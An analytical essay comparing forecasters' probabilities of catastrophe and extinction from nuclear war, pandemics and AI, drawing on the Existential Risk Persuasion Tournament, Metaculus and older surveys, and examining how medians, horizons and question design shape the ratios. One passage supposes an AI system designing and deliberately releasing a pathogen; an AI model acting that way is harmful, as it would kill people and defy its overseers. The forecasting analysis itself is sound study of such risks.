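# Catastrophe and extinction forecasts: the gap for pandemics and nuclear war, and whether it applies to AI

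## Catastrophe, extinction and the ratio between their probabilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and how likely they were to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by then. Just over half of the respondents were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. The superforecasters' median answers were 4 percent for the first event and 0.074 percent for the second.

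The superforecasters' figures imply that a nuclear catastrophe has about a one in 54 chance of ending in human extinction. That seems low for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The toll would be roughly ten times that of the Second World War, and the disaster would presumably wreck much of the trade, government and farming on which the survivors depend. The forecasters may be right that humans are very hard to wipe out, since weapons have physical limits and some people have survived every disaster so far. Or the gap may be partly due to how the institute asked its questions. The reason matters for artificial intelligence, where the same forecasters put catastrophe at only five or six times the probability of extinction. That ratio looks too small if the nuclear gap reflects how hard it is to kill everyone by any means, but the nuclear gap may have no bearing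 on AI if it reflects facts about warheads and soot.

### Four outcomes

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that definitions in earlier writing on AI risk ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction. His team spent about six months on its own definitions before asking anyone for a forecast. Two of the four terms below come from that work.

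| Term | What has to happen | Survivors, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years | About 7.2 billion |
| Near-extinction | The population falls by at least 95 percent within 25 years | Up to 400 million |
| Extinction | No humans remain, or fewer than 5,000 | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity loses its long-term potential | Any number |

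Catastrophe and extinction are the tournament's terms. Near-extinction is the outcome in a series of questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts.

A disaster that killed 95 percent of people would still leave about 400 million alive. Reducing the population from 7.2 billion to 400 million means killing 17 of every 18 people. Reducing it from 400 million to 5,000 means killing all but one in 80,000, and those 400 million would include most of the people who are hardest to reach. A forecast of near-extinction is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of extinction, though tables often put them side by side. In the institute's post on biological risks, Bridget Williams and her colleagues list a Metaculus figure for a 95 percent decline among estimates of extinction, but warn that the outcomes differ.

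With a threshold of 5,000 people, whoever judges the question does not have to check whether anyone at all survived. But extinction in the tournament's sense could occur while several thousand people were still alive, and they might conceivably recover.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so the term does not measure the number of deaths. Extinction qualifies, and so would a regime that permanently subjugated seven billion people without killing any of them. A plague that killed all but 400 million people would not qualify if the survivors went on to rebuild. Karger used the term more loosely in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, to cover both the extinction questions and the questions about a tenth of humanity dying. Ord's definition is the better one to keep because other terms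 already exist for death tolls.

### From a ratio to a conditional probability

The catastrophe-to-extinction ratio is the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of extinction from the same cause by the same date. For the superforecasters' nuclear weapons forecasts, the ratio is 4 / 0.074, or about 54.

Turned upside down, the ratio becomes easier to think about. The conditional probability of extinction is the chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, ends in extinction. By the usual definition,

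P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction and catastrophe) / P(catastrophe).

If extinction can only happen through a catastrophe, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe leads to extinction is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe, which is 0.074% / 4%, or about 1.9 percent. Out of 100,000 possible futures, 4,000 contain a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 74 of those end in extinction.

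The conversion separates how likely the disaster is from how deadly it would be if it happened, which an extinction forecast combines into one number. The Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear experts gave a probability of catastrophe twice that of the superforecasters, but a probability of extinction more than seven times theirs. The institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot.

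Because both probabilities are for the same date, a war in 2098 whose last survivors die in 2105 counts as a catastrophe by 2100 but not as an extinction. Such cases make up a larger share of catastrophes at shorter horizons, which raises the ratio. The superforecasters' ratio for nuclear weapons is about 500 for 2030, 183 for 2050 and 54 for 2100. The delay alone probably does not explain this ninefold change, since it would account for a factor of about two and a half if the yearly chance of war were constant and the last deaths came five years after the war. Growing arsenals could explain some of the rest, but the superforecasters expected the world's stock of warheads to rise only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. People may also be unable to estimate probabilities as small as 0.001 percent with any precision.

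The ratio of two group medians can also differ from the ratio that a typical member of the group believes in. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 1, 4 and 10 percent, and the probability of extinction at 0.1, 0.001 and 0.08 percent, respectively. The medians are 4 and 0.08 percent, so the group's ratio is 50. The forecasters' own ratios are 10, 4,000 and 125, with a median of 125. The superforecasters' figure of 54 is a ratio of group medians, and quite possibly few of them would have given it if asked directly.

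### How the tournament worked

The numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two counts, but that must be a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the nuclear questions. The superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The experts answered advertisements or came through organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories. Williams cautions that such a group does not represent its fields as a whole. Few of the experts specialised in any one risk; for example, 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear questions.

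Karger described four stages of forecasting to Rodriguez and Harris. First, each person made forecasts alone. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts from every field, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. Next they merged these into mixed teams, whose members argued and revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Everyone had to answer the core questions about catastrophe and extinction, for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

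Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Each team also wrote a shared document giving the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones, along with the main points of uncertainty. These documents are the main evidence for why the forecasters thought extinction so much less likely than catastrophe. The evidence is imperfect because some people wrote a great deal and others very little, and some arguments that changed people's forecasts may not have been written down.

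*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, although the institute had hoped to bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so experience since then has not shown which group to trust.

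The institute reports each group's median from the final stage. When most forecasts are this small, a single high one can distort the mean. If 87 people answer 0.01 percent and one answers 20 percent, the mean is about 0.24 percent, more than twenty times the median of 0.01 percent.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasting contests normally reward accuracy, but forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 could not be checked in time to reward the forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this kind of forecasting as having extreme stakes, slow feedback on accuracy and elusive proxies for the long-run outcome. For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. Participants gave their own probability and separately predicted the superforecasters'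 and experts' forecasts.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two independent teams and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster believes the other team is careful and accurate, her best guess at its median is her own best guess at the truth, so she does the research and reports what she finds.

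But forecasters can also win with less effort. In the paper's example, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. With no effort they would say zero, a quick search would give 100 million, and serious modelling would give 500 million. Matching on any of these numbers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The paper then assumes that everyone knows at least one of the three always does serious work, and that everyone believes serious work will lead them all to the same answer. Under those assumptions, matching on 500 million is the only stable outcome.

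The second assumption is the doubtful one for extinction forecasts. Months of serious work did not lead superforecasters and experts to the same answer, and their estimates of the probability of extinction from nuclear war still differed by a factor of seven. To win the prize, participants had to predict what another group believed, which is a different skill from judging how a nuclear war would end.

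Private knowledge is also a problem. If a forecaster knows of an obscure, relevant article and doubts that the other team has seen it, she can best predict their median by leaving it out. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams solve this, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. For 13 people, the number of nuclear experts who answered the tournament's question, the chance is about 25 percent.

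The 2021 paper tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the controls. This is decent evidence that the incentive makes people try. But such a test needs questions whose answers become known, and there is no comparable test for forecasts that put the chance of an unprecedented event by 2100 well under one percent.

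### Why the pandemic forecasts are thinner

The tournament handled pathogens differently because its organisers worried about information hazards. A team writing the most persuasive account of how a disease could kill everyone might produce something useful to a person who wanted to try it. The main tournament therefore covered only lesser biological events, such as laboratory escapes, biological weapons attacks and a pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity in five years. According to Williams, participants answered questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussing them or giving reasons.

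The pandemic ratio is therefore based on much less data than the nuclear one. Fourteen biorisk experts completed the survey at the start and only seven at the end, so the experts' final median on each question is one person's answer, the fourth highest of seven. The number of superforecasters fell from 89 to 73. The survey also asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately, so a single figure for pandemics is the sum of two medians.

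### A slow decline, and a pathogen released by an AI

The conversion from 54 to 1.9 percent assumed that extinction always involves a catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. A slower process could in principle cause extinction without ever reaching that rate.

Extinction by 2100 would have to include a catastrophe, though, because there is not enough time for a slower decline. If some cause killed just under a tenth of the people alive in every five-year period from the end of the tournament to the end of the century, there would be about 15.6 such periods. Since 0.9 to the power of 15.6 is roughly 0.19, about 1.5 billion of the original 8 billion people would survive it. Even if births stopped, far more than 5,000 of the children alive in 2022 would still be alive in 2100. It is therefore valid to divide the probability of extinction by 2100 by the probability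 of catastrophe by then.

Over longer spans it fails. At the same rate, and ignoring births, the population would drop below 5,000 after nearly seven centuries, and falling birth rates could bring that forward a good deal. A disease that made everyone infertile would kill nobody, yet it would end in extinction some time in the following century. For horizons like these the extinctions that never involve a catastrophe have to come out of the numerator first:

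P(extinction | catastrophe) = [P(extinction) − P(extinction without catastrophe)] / P(catastrophe).

The institute has since asked a smaller group about bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe for that period could overstate how often a catastrophe turns into extinction.

The other hard case concerns the words "from the same cause". If an AI system designed a pathogen and released it on purpose, the deaths could be attributed to either the disease or the AI. Williams raises this possibility because biorisk experts put the overall danger from pathogens well above the superforecasters' figure, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for the specific routes in the questions, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons. The experts may have been thinking of a route that the questions missed. The tournament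 defined a non-state actor as an individual, a group of individuals or an organisation without official ties to a state, and an AI acting by itself arguably fits none of these.

Whether forecasters count a pathogen released by an AI under AI or under pandemics can change a ratio a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pandemics without any AI involvement carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 0.01 percent chance of extinction, a ratio of 100. Suppose also that a pathogen released by an AI adds 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent, and that all other AI disasters carry 2 percent and 0.4 percent. If forecasters count the released pathogen under AI, the AI ratio is 5 and the pandemic ratio is 100. If they count it under pandemics, the AI ratio is still 5, but the pandemic ratio drops to about 14. If they count it under both, each ratio is correct for its category, but adding the categories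 together overstates the total risk.

Some teams discussing the tournament's AI questions named a pathogen made by an AI as one way AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so the AI figures include at least part of this risk. We can't tell whether the same people also included it in their answers about engineered pathogens, because nobody had to explain those answers.

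## The estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI side by side

The table below gives fourteen ratios for 2100, including the superforecasters' nuclear ratio of 54. They range from 3 to about 560. Nuclear, biorisk and AI experts are participants who specialise in the risk they were forecasting. Existential-risk researchers study threats to humanity in general, and "experts in other fields" are people such as AI or climate specialists forecasting nuclear war. The public's figures come from a separate survey of people outside the tournament. Numbers in brackets show how many people answered the catastrophe question.

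| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters (88) | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 1.9% |
| | Experts in other fields (45) | 8% | 0.19% | 42 | 2.4% |
| | Nuclear experts (13) | 8% | 0.55% | 15 | 6.9% |
| | Existential-risk researchers (15) | 7.24% | 0.7% | 10 | 9.7% |
| | Public (478) | 10% | 2% | 5 | 20% |
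| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters (73) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 1.3% |
| | Biorisk experts (7) | 3% | 1% | 3 | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters (73) | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 | 0.18% |
| | Biorisk experts (7) | 0.85% | 0.01% | 85 | 1.2% |
| AI | Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 18% |
| | AI experts (30) | 12% | 3% | 4 | 25% |
| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 | 8.6% |
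| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 9 | 11% |
| | Experts | 20% | 6% | 3.3 | 30% |

The nuclear medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk, and the pathogen medians come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). The write-up of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute lists the medians for AI and for other natural causes, along with the superforecasters' total. The experts' total is in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

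Superforecasters are the only group in the table with a median for every cause, so their forecasts allow the cleanest comparison between causes. They thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The order reverses entirely because their ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk was much lower for AI. With the same ratio as for nuclear weapons, their AI extinction forecast would have been about 0.04 percent instead of 0.38 percent.

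AI stands out less in the specialists' forecasts. The ratio is 4 for AI experts, 3 for biorisk experts forecasting engineered pathogens, and not so far away, at 15, for nuclear experts. For anyone who trusts the specialists, the difference between AI and the other risks needs less explaining, though the three groups are different people and there were only seven biorisk experts.

### Which step the groups disagree about

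The next table splits the disagreement about extinction from each cause into two factors, one for the chance of a catastrophe and one for the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. Each column gives the specialists' figure divided by the superforecasters'. Apart from rounding, the first two columns multiply to give the third.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction | Extinction |
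|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 27 | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| AI | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| All causes | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6 |

Specialists and superforecasters disagree more about extinction than about catastrophe for every cause, but for AI the difference is slight. AI experts and superforecasters disagree a great deal about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For pathogens, the larger disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Superforecasters thought a natural pandemic catastrophe slightly more likely than the biorisk experts did, but their estimate for extinction from a natural pandemic was less than a fifth of the experts' figure.

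The institute's announcement describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio between the groups' estimates, the disagreement about extinction is nearly the same for AI (7.9) and nuclear weapons (7.4), and by far the largest for engineered pathogens. Percentage points are the natural unit for someone deciding how worried to be overall, but they are a poor unit for studying the gap, because a hundredfold disagreement between 0.01 percent and 1 percent comes to less than one percentage point.

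### Who has the smallest nuclear gap

Among tournament participants, the nuclear ratio is smaller for groups whose work is closer to the study of extinction. It is 54 for superforecasters, 42 for experts in other fields, 15 for nuclear experts and 10 for existential-risk researchers. The three expert groups gave almost the same probability of catastrophe, between 7.24 and 8 percent, so their ratios differ almost entirely because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction.

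Experts may give higher estimates because they know things that others don't, such as how a nuclear winter would affect food supplies. Another possible reason is that people who already find extinction plausible are more likely to make a career of studying it. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasts were highly correlated across topics, with people who gave higher estimates for AI tending to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. A general disposition would explain this pattern better than specific knowledge about a subject such as nuclear winter, although someone who had learned how fragile societies are might reasonably raise every estimate.

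The samples are also small, with 13 nuclear experts and 15 existential-risk researchers, so one or two people could account for the difference between a ratio of 15 and a ratio of 10. The difference between those two groups and the superforecasters is harder to attribute to chance. But the 45 experts in other fields are much closer to the superforecasters, so expertise alone does not shrink the gap.

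The public does not fit the pattern. Most members of the public have presumably never studied extinction, and their ratio of 5 is the smallest of the nuclear ratios. Their median for extinction was 2 percent, a round number that may reflect how people use small percentages more than their views on how a nuclear war would end.

### The pathogen figures

The biorisk experts' ratio of 3 for engineered pathogens implies that one in three such catastrophes would end with fewer than 5,000 people alive. This is the most alarming conditional probability in the table and the least well supported, because the median catastrophe forecast and the median extinction forecast could easily belong to different people among the seven experts. The institute's team wrote, in reply to a comment on Williams's post, that they expected their biorisk experts to be more concerned than, say, attendees at the Global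 Health Security Conference.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* gives different final medians for these experts on engineered pathogens, 0.8 percent for catastrophe and 1 percent for extinction. These figures can't both be right, because extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than one. The 0.8 percent is the superforecasters' median, so the post seems to mix the two groups' figures. Its main criticism, that the sample was small and came largely from people already worried about existential risk, still holds.

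The superforecasters' gap for engineered pathogens widened during the tournament. Between the opening and closing surveys, their median for extinction fell by about a factor of ten, while their median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. Their ratio of catastrophe to extinction was therefore probably nearer 10 than 80 at the start. The biorisk experts' extinction estimate rose slightly. Williams notes that these changes also appear among the people who completed both surveys, so they do not come from people dropping out. Nobody had discussed extinction from pathogens between the surveys, but the superforecasters had spent months on extinction from AI and nuclear weapons, and may have carried over a general view that killing everyone is very hard.

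Participants also forecast the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, which lets readers see where the probabilities drop.

| Cause | Group | More than 1% die | More than 10% die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| | Biorisk experts | 10.25% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 3.63% | 1% | 0.0018% |
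| | Biorisk experts | 8.14% | 0.85% | 0.01% |

Deaths rise tenfold between 1 percent of humanity and 10 percent, and about tenfold again between 10 percent and nearly everyone. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' probability falls by a factor of 5 over the first increase and by a factor of 80 over the second. The biorisk experts' probability falls by a factor of about 3 each time. If the experts are right, an engineered pathogen that has killed 10 percent of humanity is about as likely to go on to kill nearly everyone as one that has killed 1 percent is to reach 10 percent. The comparison is a little rough, because only the 1 percent question was part of the main tournament.

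Williams also writes that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, thought pathogens were the least likely of the three man-made risks to cause extinction. This is true of the superforecasters but doesn't seem to be true of specialists judging their own subjects. The biorisk experts' combined figure is 1.01 percent, nearly twice the nuclear experts' 0.55 percent.

### Adding up the causes

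The institute asked about the total risk from all causes as a separate question. The superforecasters' medians for the individual causes add up to about 8 percent for catastrophe, fairly close to their 9.05 percent estimate of the total. For extinction, the medians for the individual causes add up to 0.47 percent, less than half of their 1 percent estimate of the total.

Taken at face value, this leaves a 1.07 percent risk of catastrophe and a 0.53 percent risk of extinction from causes that nobody asked about. About half of the catastrophes from those causes would end in extinction, a far higher share than for AI. Some superforecasters may well have had unknown dangers in mind, but medians can produce a gap like this even if none did. Suppose three forecasters each put the risk of extinction at 1 percent, but one attributes all of it to AI, one to war and one to disease. The median for each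 cause is then zero, and the median for the total is 1 percent.

The all-causes ratio of 9 is therefore smaller than the 17 that the separate medians would give, and neither ratio describes any particular kind of disaster. Nuclear weapons account for half of the superforecasters' summed catastrophe risk but only 16 percent of their summed extinction risk. AI accounts for 27 percent of the catastrophe risk and 81 percent of the extinction risk. The overall ratio depends mostly on the weight given to AI, so applying it to war or disease would be a mistake.

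### Older estimates

A ratio needs both probabilities to come from the same people, and several well-known sets of estimates do not supply them.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) comes closest to a side-by-side comparison. It summarises an informal questionnaire they circulated at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity.

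| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio (1 billion dead to extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 33 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
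| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |

A billion deaths was about 15 percent of the world's population in 2008 and would be 10 percent of a population of 10 billion, so the middle level is close to the tournament's definition of catastrophe. But the 2008 questions had no five-year limit, and those about war and AI covered everyone killed over the whole period, so several smaller wars could add up to a billion deaths.

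In this survey too, the probabilities for war and disease fall more at the final step, from a billion deaths to extinction, than at the step before. For nuclear war, going from a million deaths to a billion is a thousandfold increase and cuts the probability by a factor of 3, while going from a billion to everyone is only about a sevenfold increase but cuts it by a factor of 10. For AI and the two kinds of nanotechnology disaster, the probability falls less at the final step than at the one before.

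Read literally, the ratio of 1 for AI means that any AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Probably few respondents believed this, since two medians can both be a round 5 percent without each person having given the same answer twice. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank responses, which may sometimes have meant zero, and warned that the results should be taken "with a grain of salt". The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably closer to the tournament's existential-risk researchers than to its superforecasters. Their nuclear ratio of 10 is the same as the researchers'.

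Metaculus users have been forecasting catastrophe and near-extinction by cause since 2018. On Metaculus, a near-extinction must also reduce the population by at least a tenth within five years, so every near-extinction is a catastrophe and the near-extinction probability can validly be divided by the catastrophe probability. In September 2023, the forecasts of catastrophe and near-extinction, which gave more weight to people with better records, were 2.86 percent and 0.06 percent for nuclear war, 1.52 percent and 0.07 percent for engineered pathogens, and 6.16 percent and 3.39 percent for AI. Natural pandemics had a catastrophe forecast of 0.62 percent but no near-extinction forecast.

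| Source | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 54 | 80 | 560 | 5.6 |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 15 | 3 | 85 | 4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Metaculus, June 2022 (near-extinction) | 31 | 32 | none | 2.0 |
| Metaculus, September 2023 (near-extinction) | 48 | 22 | none | 1.8 |

The Metaculus ratios would be larger if the questions had asked about extinction in the tournament's sense. The nuclear ratio is already large without counting the difficulty of killing people on remote islands and in isolated villages, because Metaculus users thought that only about one in 48 nuclear catastrophes would kill at least 95 percent of people. The AI ratio is harder to interpret, because it is 1.8 for near-extinction but could be much larger for extinction. The forecast on a separate Metaculus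 question about human extinction by 2100 has stood at about 0.3 percent, while the near-extinction forecasts for the different causes add up to 3.66 percent. These forecasts are consistent if most near-extinctions leave survivors. However, this comparison is weak evidence, because different people answered the different questions and nobody will be around to collect points for a correct forecast about 2100.

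Between June 2022 and September 2023, the Metaculus forecast of an AI catastrophe doubled from 3.06 to 6.16 percent, and the forecast of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56 to 3.39 percent. The ratio of catastrophe to near-extinction hardly changed, going from 1.96 to 1.82. In the tournament, AI experts put catastrophe nearly six times higher than superforecasters did, but their ratios of catastrophe to extinction were closer, at 4 and 5.6 respectively. Forecasters seem to agree roughly on how bad an AI disaster would be, even when they differ a lot on how likely it is.

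In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe but not the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. He put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1 percent from nuclear war, 3.3 percent from engineered pandemics, 0.01 percent from natural pandemics and 10 percent from AI, with a total of about one in six. The tournament's estimates can't supply the missing figures, because Ord is far more worried about AI than the superforecasters are and his definition covers outcomes in which few people die. Dividing the superforecasters' 4 percent for nuclear catastrophe by Ord's 0.1 percent gives a plausible-looking ratio of 40, but the same calculation for AI gives 0.2, which would make existential catastrophe five times as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity.

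Ord's figures can still be compared with one another. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the relative sizes of the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes, with each about ten times the next. This is roughly right for nuclear weapons and natural causes, where the factor is 10 for Ord and 17 for the superforecasters, but not for AI and nuclear weapons, where it is 100 for Ord and 5 for the superforecasters. They also disagree about whether engineered pathogens or nuclear war is the greater danger, as Ord puts the risk from pathogens 33 times higher, while the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear war about 7 times higher.

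The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates for AI do have two levels. Hadshar lists about 14 percent for a disaster by 2070 caused by AI systems seeking power, and 5 percent for an existential catastrophe. The ratio is nearly 3, in line with the other figures for AI. The resemblance may be a coincidence, though, because his lower level is damage of more than a trillion dollars, which need not involve many deaths, and his upper level is Ord's loss of potential.

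Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, put the chance of an "infinite impact" by 2115 at 0.005 percent for nuclear war and 0.01 percent for biological risks. They called these numbers placeholder estimates, to be refined later. The executive summary, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, defines an infinite impact as the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. It also defines an "infinite impact threshold", an event big enough to set off a chain of events that could lead to such a collapse. The idea is similar to the tournament's pairing of catastrophe and extinction, since Pamlin and Armstrong thought that none of their twelve risks was likely to produce an infinite impact directly. But dividing the probability of an infinite impact by the probability of crossing the threshold would not give the tournament's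 ratio, because the threshold depends on how unstable society becomes and has no fixed death toll. A war that killed a tenth of humanity might or might not cross it.

These older sources show the same pattern of disagreement as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute lists estimates for nuclear extinction or similar outcomes that range from Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005 percent to 1.58 percent, a difference of more than 300 times. The higher figure is a 2021 extrapolation of how much nuclear risk contributes to total existential risk. Some of the gap exists because the estimates cover different outcomes. By contrast, the estimates of nuclear catastrophe from the superforecasters, the specialists, the 2008 conference, the public and Metaculus all lie between about 2 and 10 percent.

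### Forecasts since 2022

The tournament's forecasts for nuclear weapons and pathogens appear to be the latest that cover both catastrophe and extinction. The 2025 paper by Karger and colleagues describes those 2022 forecasts, and the institute's 2025 accuracy report covers only questions whose answers are already known.

Newer surveys of biological risk have asked different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed specialists about the risk from the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and 46 of the 1,500 people invited took part. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. An epidemic can count without killing anything like a tenth of humanity, so these figures can't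 be used to calculate a ratio of extinction to catastrophe. In 2026 Sabra and colleagues surveyed 13 biosecurity experts, who were slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than engineered ones, but that survey also didn't produce a pair of probabilities to compare.

The AI figures are the most likely to be out of date. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the Metaculus forecasts for AI doubled over roughly the following year. If the tournament's participants changed their minds in a similar way, 2.13 and 0.38 percent would both be lower than their current estimates, though the ratio between the two might be about the same.

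## How much of the gap comes from the way the forecasts were made

The ratios so far depend on what forecasters believed about war, disease and AI, but also on how the institute summarised the answers, which dates it asked about, who agreed to take part, and how people turn a tiny probability into a number. These factors could plausibly raise or lower the superforecasters' nuclear ratio of 54 several-fold. Only the difficulty of stating tiny probabilities could change it by orders of magnitude, and nobody seems to have tested that effect on those forecasters.

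A distortion affects the ratio only if it affects the two probabilities differently. Suppose forecasters multiply the true probability of catastrophe by a factor *a* and the true probability of extinction by a factor *b*. Then

reported ratio = true ratio × *a* / *b*.

If forecasters overstate the probability of catastrophe and the probability of extinction by a factor of two each, the ratio between them is still right. If they overstate catastrophe twofold and extinction tenfold, the reported ratio of catastrophe to extinction is a fifth of the true one. The extinction probabilities are much smaller, and people have much less practice with numbers of that size, so the extinction forecasts are probably off by a larger factor than the catastrophe forecasts.

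### Medians

In an earlier example, three forecasters had a group ratio of 50, but the median of their individual ratios was 125. The group ratio can also be too high, as it is for these five invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Ben | 1% | 0.2% | 5 |
| Carla | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |
| David | 6% | 0.08% | 75 |
| Eva | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

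The median catastrophe forecast is Carla's 4 percent and the median extinction forecast is David's 0.08 percent, so the ratio between them is 50. But the median of the five people's individual ratios is 10, so three of the five think at least one catastrophe in ten would end in extinction.

Suppose instead that the same ten answers came from people who were consistently gloomy or cheerful, so that whoever gave the lowest catastrophe forecast also gave the lowest extinction forecast, and so on. The group's ratio would still be 50, but the median personal ratio would be 30. The tournament's forecasters were probably fairly consistent, since people who worried more about one risk tended to worry more about the others. That should limit the error, but we still don't know its direction. The individual answers are public, so anyone could work out the median personal ratio, although some superforecasters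 put extinction at exactly zero, which makes their ratio infinite.

Averages would probably give a smaller gap than medians, because a few high answers raise the average for extinction by a larger factor than the average for catastrophe. In the invented group, the averages are 4.3 percent for catastrophe and 0.168 percent for extinction, a ratio of 26, which is about half the ratio of the medians. The median describes the typical forecaster well, but someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the averages, because a small chance that Carla is right about extinction adds more to the total than David's and Eva's forecasts combined.

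### Why the ratio falls at longer horizons

The superforecasters' nuclear ratio falls from about 500 for 2030 to 54 for 2100. In the medians Hadshar lists for each date, the ratio falls even more steeply for AI but does not fall for natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions.

| Cause | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 500 | 183 | 54 |
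| AI | Superforecasters | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI | AI experts | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Natural causes other than disease | Superforecasters | 6.5 | 11 | 12 |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 85 | 13 | 9 |

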